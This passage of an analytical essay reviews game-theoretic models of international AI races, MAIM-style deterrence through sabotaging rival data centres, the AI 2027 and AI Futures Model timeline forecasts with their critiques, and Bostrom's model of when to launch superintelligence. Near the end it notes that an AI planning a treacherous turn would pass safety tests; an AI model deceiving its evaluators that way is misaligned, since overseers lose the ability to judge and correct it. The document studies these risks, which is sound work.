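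Some danger remains even when the prize is shared. If both sides eventually build the technology, both can cause the disaster, and each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this makes states less careful. Compared with the case where only the winner's precautions matter, the formula for two uninformed states whose precautions matter equally gives half the safety level at e = 1 and three quarters at e = 0.5.

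Robert Trager also wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed* with Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. It models a race in which states can wait until they understand a technology better. They found that a laggard holds back from risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning. A capable laggard facing a bitter rival will use the risky technology, and in that case the risk falls if the laggard catches up. They also warn of risk compensation, in which making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can persuade a state to use it sooner, which can cancel the benefit.

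*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a test of similar incentives on people. In each round, a player advanced one step by choosing safe development or one and a half by choosing unsafe development, and the player who got further won a prize. Players who fell behind took more risks. However, an accident cost only the winner's own earnings, so the players weren't putting anyone else at risk.

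In *The IAEA Solution*, another of Trager's models, written with Stafford, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both can prefer to keep this agreement without outside enforcement. But when the rewards of being first are high, the agreement works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

### When states would rather pause

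In Armstrong's game, a disaster is no worse than losing to a bitter enemy, since both are worth 0 at e = 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows disaster to be far worse than losing. Two states each choose to race or to pause for maximum safety, and a win by a racing state carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage, so the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W. C is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

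For two evenly matched states and fairly low uncertainty about the technology (σ = 0.1), the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | A state pauses even if its rival races if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 2.0 |

Between the two thresholds, each state wants to pause if the other does and race if the other does, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. A smaller prize makes a mutual pause easier to sustain and a one-sided pause more attractive. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other takes the opportunity to race.

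If both states "pause" in this model, one of them still wins safely, so a pause resembles an agreement to develop superintelligence carefully more than a permanent ban. Racing also reduces safety only from 100% to 85% in the model, and nobody knows whether a pause would remove all the risk.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the winner-takes-all premise to argue against racing. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, a rival has reason to start a war to stop another state from gaining it, and losing control of the system would be extremely dangerous. The paper concludes that rational states face a problem of trust and should cooperate. This is a good reply to someone who wants to race *because* the prize is decisive, but it requires governments to believe in the risk of losing control as firmly as they believe in the prize.

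An agreement also requires each side to know whether the other is keeping it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports Fudenberg and Koh's finding that two firms have more trouble pacing themselves when they can hide their capabilities. Armstrong's case for ignorance, which seems to conflict with this finding, assumes that teams choose only once and cannot make agreements. Secrecy may therefore calm a race that nobody is trying to stop, but seriously hinder efforts to stop one.

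### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears a winner-takes-all race can also wreck its rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on this option in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They assume that sole possession of superintelligence could give a state a "strategic monopoly on power", for instance by letting it find every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher or shoot down any missiles fired in return.

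Such a project threatens rival states whether it succeeds or fails. If the state keeps control of its AI, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Rivals would therefore disrupt the project with cyberattacks on training runs or, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, no state would try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they recommend clear rules of escalation, data centres far from cities, and enough transparency for rivals to see what each is doing. The rest of their strategy is to strengthen a country's own AI industry and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

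Mazarr's RAND Corporation essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat of attack isn't credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, so each side would watch the other with growing suspicion and might start a war by mistake. If one side reached superintelligence before an attack, it might be able to block it.

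His best objection is that MAIM depends on first strikes being possible and useful, which weakens the analogy with nuclear weapons. Mutual assured destruction was stable because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, so neither gained by hurrying. Deterrence might still work if sabotage took few resources, was reversible and was easy to keep below the level of war, but such sabotage would probably delay a determined state rather than stop it.

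Mazarr proposes restraint, assurance and resilience instead. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and work together on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would gather good intelligence and keep its AI from falling decisively behind. Above all, they would protect infrastructure, disperse and harden data centres, and prepare society to keep working during disruption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing it.

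This proposal depends on a different forecast. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single advance would let one country disarm another. When small leads aren't decisive, it can be reassuring for rivals to be equally capable and know a great deal about each other. If Mazarr is wrong, part of his advice could backfire, because such rivals are in the most dangerous position in Armstrong's game, where a lead of zero means a safety level of zero.

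### Would AGI give one country a decisive lead?

History offers some support for Mazarr's forecast. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND Europe report republished in 2026, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) point out that inventions have rarely caused sudden shifts in military power. People who believe in a decisive lead often cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with better technology quickly defeated the world's fourth-largest army. But Iraq's troops were also badly trained, and the country was isolated. Negele and colleagues conclude that AGI would not inevitably cause a military upheaval or explosive economic growth. But past weapons are an imperfect guide, because human researchers invented them one at a time, and AI might speed up all military research at once.

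In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report two further reasons for doubt. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent adversary, and other writers expect spies to erase any lead. Rendall and his co-authors don't treat either point as settled. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, but warn that talk of a race could prompt it to start racing.

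Rendall and colleagues are sceptical of a 2024 proposal by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to stay far enough ahead to use part of its lead to work on alignment. Armstrong's game partly supports the proposal, since a leader whose advantage is public can take more precautions and still win. But the game assigns capabilities at random, whereas a real attempt to pull ahead may provoke the rival to speed up or attack. The leader must also choose to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the current US administration would.

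Doubts about a decisive lead reduce the danger only if governments share them. Rendall and his co-authors note that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make a state quick to attack in a crisis. A team likewise decides how far to cut corners on safety according to what it believes second place is worth. A government that exaggerates the prize to win support for its AI programme may therefore make the race more dangerous, even if coming second would do the country little harm.

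## Simulated timelines: AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Race models leave out when the race might end. Forecasters estimate that date by running many random simulations, as Davidson and Houlden did for a software explosion. Each run produces a date for a milestone, and if 30% of the runs reach it by 2030, the model's probability of reaching it by then is 30%. Davidson and Houlden's simulations start when AI takes over AI research, but a timeline starts from today's AI, so it also needs assumptions about how long AI will take to reach that point.

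Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model measured this distance in computing power. He guessed that training an AI able to do all human cognitive work would take 10^36 operations, and that training one able to do a fifth of it would take one ten-thousandth as many. In the model, once AI could do 6% of the work, investors would notice and spend much more, and AI would increasingly help with the research. On his best guesses, AI could do a fifth of cognitive work by about 2036 and all of it by 2040.

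A critic who examined the code found that raising the computing required for full automation a thousandfold, while leaving the requirement for 20% automation unchanged, made the 6% milestone arrive about two and a half years earlier. The code placed every level of automation on a single curve fitted to Davidson's requirements for 20% and full automation, so raising the requirement for the hardest jobs lowered it for the easiest. In this case, the computing needed to automate 5% of the work fell about twelvefold. Nobody had argued for this effect, and it disappeared when the critic tied the easy jobs to the 20% level instead.

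The inputs affected the results even more than the code did. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data his model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### How AI 2027 got its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within one year. Research supplements and code accompany the scenario. The main milestones are a superhuman coder, which does any coding task the best engineers can do, but much faster and more cheaply; a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary; and superintelligence.

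The team considered 2027, the year in the title, the single most likely one, but the median of a forecast with a long tail of later dates can fall years after its peak. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that others on the team had later medians. He suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

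The story has two endings, "race" and "slowdown", which branch from roughly the same premises. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were aiming for accuracy and weren't recommending either. Still, the choice to slow down is the turning point, so the scenario makes a case for being able to slow down. But even if the AI turns out to be aligned, *Introducing AI 2027* predicts that power will go by default to a double-digit number of technology oligarchs and members of the US executive branch.

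The simpler of the two timeline methods extended a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI abilities. METR times human professionals on a set of mostly software tasks. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. They then chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose ten years of work, while a colleague chose a month and a half. They added some time for the AI to become cheap, and shortened the total because they expected AI to speed up research along the way. The other method started from the date when AI was expected to max out a test of research engineering, then estimated how much longer it would take to handle real work at an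 AI company.

A separate forecast covered takeoff. For each pair of milestones, the team guessed how long human researchers would need to get from the first to the second without AI, and how much AI would speed them up. Suppose, for illustration, that people alone would need four years, and that AI makes progress five times as fast at the first milestone and 25 times as fast at the second. If the speed-up grows by a steady percentage as the work advances, the work takes about five months.

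### The curve that reaches infinity

A computational physicist published a long critique of the timelines forecast in June 2025. The most serious objection was to one of the two growth curves. The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to plain exponential growth and to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the second curve, n doublings take

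4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months.

As n grows, this approaches but never exceeds 45 months. The AI therefore reaches an infinite time horizon around the end of 2028, whatever its starting time horizon. For any later date, the formula returns a meaningless complex number.

The table shows how long each curve takes, before any allowance for AI speeding up research. It counts a month as 167 working hours.

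| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

On the superexponential curve, an AI that starts out sixty billion times less capable arrives only eight months later. When one reader ran the team's simulation with the 15-nanosecond start, the median moved to 2035 because the exponential runs took much longer, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

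The team replied that their thinking about this curve was underdeveloped when they published it, but that they should have given it *more* weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. If AI can reach that horizon with a finite amount of computing and research, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks takes few new skills, since both mostly require good planning and noticing mistakes.

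The first argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the upward bend begins or how sharp it is, and a 10% reduction starting immediately is a strong claim about both. The critic accepted that the curve might work as a short-term approximation, and the team did switch to another method for the period after the AI becomes a superhuman coder. But if the bend accounts for most of the predicted progress before that point, the forecast depends mainly on the assumptions about the bend.

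The critic also complained that the simulations hid this uncertainty. They varied the first doubling time but used the same 15-minute start and 10% reduction in every run, even though METR's measurements had wide error bars. The reduction was also one of the most influential numbers in the model, and Lifland's revised version let it vary. The forecasters agreed that many differently shaped curves would fit the historical data, but they defended publishing one because they thought a few explicit scenarios were better than none.

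The model also fitted the past badly when run backwards. The team blamed a coding bug, and said that fixing it made the superexponential curve fit much better and the exponential one worse. They admitted that the good fit was partly luck, as they hadn't checked it before publication. They also withdrew an argument for superexponential growth, that companies now release models sooner after training, after the critic pointed out that earlier releases would make recent progress look faster than it was. They apologised for sharing a graph that didn't show a typical run and paid the critic $500.

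Fixing only the bug in how the model handled research speed-ups moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. With Lifland's numbers, all the corrections from critics, plus a few small ones from the team, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

The critic concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little support. Lifland answered that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is betting on how long lawyers will be needed, even if they never write down a probability. That is a good reason to make forecasts, but someone can accept it and still give this model very little weight.

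### The AI Futures Model, step by step

In December 2025 the same group, by then called the AI Futures Project, replaced both forecasts with a single model. The model's main inputs are the leading company's computing power and human workforce, along with guesses about how these turn into better AI.

The first stage ends with an *automated coder*, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, which is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder. The model again extends METR's trend to a chosen horizon, but measures progress in effective compute, the combination of computing power and better algorithms, instead of calendar time. Progress towards the milestone therefore slows if investment slows and quickens if AI speeds up research. Users can choose exponential or superexponential growth, and the choice still matters a great deal. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, exponential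 growth delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034.

The second stage runs from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher. AI now writes experiments very quickly, but the company has limited computing power to run them. Progress therefore depends more and more on "research taste", or skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results, which lets a researcher get more from the same computers.

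In the third stage, AI does all the research, and better taste alone can sustain an explosion if taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. This condition plays much the same role as r > 1 in the growth equations. Each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the last in the AI 2027 forecast, but takes 1.2 times as long in the new model's median case. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take just over three months in the old model and 26 months in the new one.

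That comparison leaves out new chips and better coding, which the new model includes and which can keep takeoff going. The runs also vary widely around the median. In 38% of them successive doublings get faster, and 17% are at least as explosive as the AI 2027 forecast. With Lifland's numbers, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three. Superintelligence here means an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. Lifland then raised the two figures to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip-making and the wider economy.

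With median settings and a superexponential trend, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed the five years roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
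| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

Compared with the old model's exponential version, the delay was 3.25 years.

The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research without anyone noticing, the same mistake Solomonoff made in 1985. Correcting it caused part of the delay in the first row. Such changes to the model contributed much more to the delay than new evidence about AI did.

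### A year of moving forecasts

The forecasters don't simply publish what the model says. They adjust its output for things it leaves out, and these are the medians they settled on:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
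| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is for a harder milestone, so the final shift is bigger than it looks. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median was about 2030.

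The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave two main reasons for the April change. New models had kept up METR's faster recent trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had also impressed Kokotajlo, who lowered the time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

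By August the team had grown unhappy with time horizons, because nobody knew which horizon would be long enough, or whether any would. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simple version of their forecast subtracts one from the uplift, so that no help counts as zero, and assumes that the result doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the arrival of an automated coder in May 2028.

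This is much more sensitive to the starting data than the curve in AI 2027 was, and the available estimates differ widely. A METR study measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people enthusiastic about AI tools were less likely to take part. A staff survey at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

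Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue all gave similar dates. In its fuller account, the AI Futures Project concedes that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the numbers, so the agreement is only modest evidence for those dates.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) separately checked the scenario's own predictions and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and by August to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures. Research speed-up lagged well behind the other measures, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. The whole takeoff forecast depends on that speed-up, so a good score on data-centre spending or benchmarks gives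 little evidence about whether the forecast is right.

METR then published evidence on the speed-up itself, after its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Their main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the company's models have improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Four fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

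Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had not expected a speed-up this large. Less than three months before *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, even the most aggressive version of their model had given it under a 4% chance of happening by November. The update put the real world five months ahead of AI 2027. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

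They checked this with several simpler extrapolations, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027 or the middle of 2028. They also kept only the AI Futures Model runs that matched the new speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. That forecast comes from the few runs that happened to get the speed-up right when the model as a whole got it wrong, although filtering runs is a legitimate way to update a model. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. They are still working out why the original model was wrong.

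### Is the latest forecast any better?

The METR report is the best evidence yet on how much AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders can't examine its most important part. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including more than half of the evidence METR found most convincing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that the company called this material proprietary. It also reports that a co-founder agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said the size of the speed-up was hard to determine.

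The pace also comes from tests with clear right answers. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that work inside OpenAI and Google is messier, and that AI completes far shorter tasks there than METR's trend or AI 2027 would suggest. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either projected. This is a serious objection to forecasts built on time horizons, but a weaker one to the November update, which starts from how fast a company's models are improving. AI could still be bad at long, messy tasks while helping its developers a great deal with the many short ones.

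The record of recent forecasts supports the faster dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and Todd himself had all expected too little. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they had overestimated progress only slightly. This doesn't make a superhuman researcher in 2027 likely, but it weakens the case for presuming that each new forecast is hype.

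### What a moving date can support

A policy that depends on the median would have changed direction twice in a year. When Kokotajlo's dates moved later in November 2025, Marcus called for a reconsideration of national policy in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, and reported that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was annoyed at having been misled. Twelve months later, Kokotajlo's forecast had returned to 2027. A government that dropped its preparations after the first revision would have had little time to restart them.

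The 10th percentile of the forecast moved much less than the median. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by the middle of 2027. In August 2026, the 10% date was June 2027, although the median had come forward by about two years and the 90th percentile by about fifteen. Anyone who thought a 10% chance was enough to justify better security or outside testing could have ignored all the changes over that period. The case for a policy worth having only if AI arrives soon, such as an emergency halt, depends much more on the median.

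In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He draws a similar lesson, that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, and also if it fails when AI development takes longer.

Governments can also tie rules to measurements instead of dates. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic, for example, plans to have stronger protection against theft and better monitoring of its internal AI development by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. A rule like this works whether that happens in 2027 or 2035, but someone has to be able to tell when the company has reached that point. A speed-up of 1.7 from AI falls a little short of it, and METR would not have been surprised if the total acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. With most of the evidence redacted, outsiders would have to take the company's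 word or METR's. A rule like this therefore first requires regular access for independent measurers, which is cheap and useful under almost any forecast.

The forecasters themselves go much further. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher and China could probably steal the method for training one. According to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, their longer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would delay superintelligence until 2040, open data centres and training to outside scrutiny, and tax the proceeds of automation to pay people who lose their jobs.

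An early date makes a pause more urgent, but the case for a pause also depends on the claim about alignment, which none of these simulations tests. Since August, the team has explicitly assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts therefore describe the development that a pause would have to interrupt, but they don't show how long the pause should last or what people would gain from the extra time.

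## When to build superintelligence: Bostrom's timing model and the case for a ban

How long a pause should last depends on what people lose while they wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) measures this loss in years of life. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a superintelligence with safe goals could cure disease and reverse ageing. He prefers to compare building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart condition, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do. The patient has to decide whether to have the operation and when.

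### Launch now or never

The simplest version of the model offers two choices, which are to launch superintelligence today or never to build it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom assumes, everyone would keep the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

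(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any x below about 97%.

Bostrom thinks 1,400 years is conservative, since a superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill 20-year-olds. But the result depends almost entirely on that estimate. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to stop, the threshold would fall to 33%. Someone who doubts that AI could cure ageing but agrees with Bostrom about everything else should therefore accept only about a third as much risk.

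In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily. He also said it would be misleading to take the model to mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, because the model leaves out so much.

### How long to wait

People could also wait to launch until safety research has made launching less dangerous. They then have to weigh the risk of dying before the launch against the risk of dying from it. In a simplified version of Bostrom's model, the risk of disaster, P, falls at a rate of k a year, people die at a rate of m a year, and life after a successful launch is so long that the years before it hardly count.

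Waiting one more year lowers the risk by k × P. But a fraction m of the population dies during that year, and each of them loses a 1 − P chance of a very long life. Waiting is worthwhile while k × P is larger than m × (1 − P), so the best moment to launch comes when

P = m / (k + m).

A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to an annual risk of death (m) of 2.5%. If the risk from launching falls by 10% a year (k), the best time to launch is when it reaches 20%. At a starting risk of 50%, another year of waiting adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of surviving the launch but takes away 1.25 because they might die first, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. At 20%, the gain and the loss are both 2 points. The risk takes about nine years to fall from 50% to 20%. Under Bostrom's full formula, which also counts the years before the launch and deaths after it, the best time to launch is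 after 9.4 years, when the risk is 18.6%.

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If research halves the risk every year, the optimal wait under the full formula is only 3.9 years from a 50% starting risk, because the work is soon done. If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, the optimal wait is zero, because too many people would die during a delay for too little extra safety. A low starting risk also favours an early launch. On Carlsmith's original numbers, the risk once dangerous systems exist was about 8%. Counting disempowerment as death, the simplified rule would justify waiting only if k were above 29%.

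The 2.5% death rate has received too little scrutiny. The model applies it to everyone, regardless of age. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Under the simplified rule, m = 0.75% means launching when the risk falls to 7%, which takes almost 20 years from a starting risk of 50%. The best delay would be somewhat shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but a more realistic death rate could still nearly double the recommended wait.

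AI's power to do good also affects the timing, but only up to a point. The table uses Bostrom's full formula, with his 2.5% death rate and research that cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| Life expectancy after success | Launching beats never launching if the risk is below | Best risk at which to launch | Delay from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 6.4% | 19.5 years |
| 100 years | 60% | 11.5% | 13.9 years |
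| 1,400 years | 97% | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| Unlimited | 100% | 19.2% | 9.1 years |

Once people expect to live for centuries, making the benefit even larger hardly matters compared with their chance of living to receive it. But a good medical advance that falls short of curing ageing justifies waiting about twice as long as a cure would.

### What the extra years are worth

The calculation so far gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as a year of life now. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years people can currently expect are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice a normal one, down from 35 times, and the threshold for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to 44%.

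Bostrom then makes two further changes. He supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which makes people keener to launch. He also allows extra years to lose value as life gets longer, which makes them more cautious. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, even though it leaves their life expectancy unchanged. These are his recommended delays from a starting risk of 50%:

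| What counts | Research cuts the risk by 10% a year | Research cuts the risk by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | None |
| With 3% discounting | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Also, life becomes twice as good | 6.7 years | None |
| Also, extra years lose value | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The delay before launch that Bostrom's model recommends stays between about seven and eleven years if safety progress is fairly quick. Slow progress makes it range from no delay to a generation, depending on values that reasonable people disagree about. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers, which seems wise.

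Discounting can also shorten the delay. If life after the launch is ten times as good as life now, a 3% discount rate cuts the delay from 9.1 years to 4.1, because impatient people don't want to wait for something so much better.

The best date also differs from person to person. In the simplified rule with k = 10%, someone with ten years left to live would want to launch once the risk fell to 50%, while someone with 60 years left would wait until it fell to 14%. Bostrom argues that ill and poor people have less to lose and more to gain, so a government that gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner. His argument assumes that the worst off would receive the benefits. One LessWrong reader pointed out that if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average remaining life expectancy would barely rise above 40 years.

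### Fast to AGI, then a pause

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once AGI exists, because researchers could study the real system instead of guessing about it and could use it to help with their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives and at 25% a year for the next year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and finally to 2% a year.

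If the risk is 50% when AGI arrives and progress later slows to 5%, the optimal policy in the model is to pause for 1.3 years and then launch, with about a 26% chance of killing everyone. If progress slows only to 10%, the optimal pause is 4.1 years, and the risk falls to just under 20%.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before launching it. Suppose that AGI is five years away, that launching today would carry a 50% risk of extinction, and that research reduces this risk by 5% a year until AGI arrives. If development isn't accelerated, the best time to launch in his model is after 6.3 years, at a risk of about 20%. If AGI could be built immediately, the best choice would be to build it now and launch after 1.3 years, at a risk of about 26%. Launching five years sooner is optimal in the model even though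 it adds six percentage points of extinction risk. Bostrom doubts that anyone can do much to change when AGI arrives, so the pause is the more practical part of the advice.

Bostrom gives good reasons to expect a burst of safety progress but doesn't measure its size, and the pause he recommends depends closely on the numbers he chose. People could also wait much longer, perhaps 50 years, if a treatment for ageing arrived without superintelligence. Several LessWrong readers complained that he never estimates how likely this is. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason for delay, but noted that it has been slow so far.

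Another version of the model adds safety tests. A system with a 30% risk of causing disaster fails each test 30% of the time, and the developers launch once the results look good enough. In the scenario with AGI five years away and 5% yearly progress, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Unlike a fixed date, this policy lets developers launch sooner if the results are reassuring and later if they aren't. But the model assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones, and an AI planning a treacherous turn would pass.

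### Getting richer instead of living longer

The economist Charles Jones asked a related question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024): how much risk should people accept to become richer? In Bostrom's summary, Jones imagines a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

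Suppose, for example, that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If people at first value a year of life at six times a year's consumption, a 1% chance of death is as bad for them as losing 6% of their consumption. That is less than the 10% they gain, so they should run the AI. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them compared with a further rise in consumption, and they should stop when it is worth ten times a year's consumption.

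If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have taken a 33% risk of extinction. If the AI is just as powerful and dangerous but each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a risk of about 4%.

Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes. Extra income matters less and less to someone who is already rich, but a longer life gives them more time to enjoy their wealth. Bostrom's willingness to take large risks therefore depends on AI extending lives. An AI that made everyone wealthy but could do little about ageing would justify far less risk.

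### Whose lives count

Bostrom counts only people alive today. On this view, extinction is bad because about eight billion people would die early, and the loss of all later generations doesn't count. He says this isn't his complete moral view, and he leaves how to minimise extinction risk for future work that he admits might never get done.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had already considered the choice for humanity as a whole. The drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish people should accept more. Under the simplified rule, if other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year and k is 10%, the best level of risk for launching falls from 20% to 1%. Reducing the risk from 50% to that level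 takes 39 years instead of nine.

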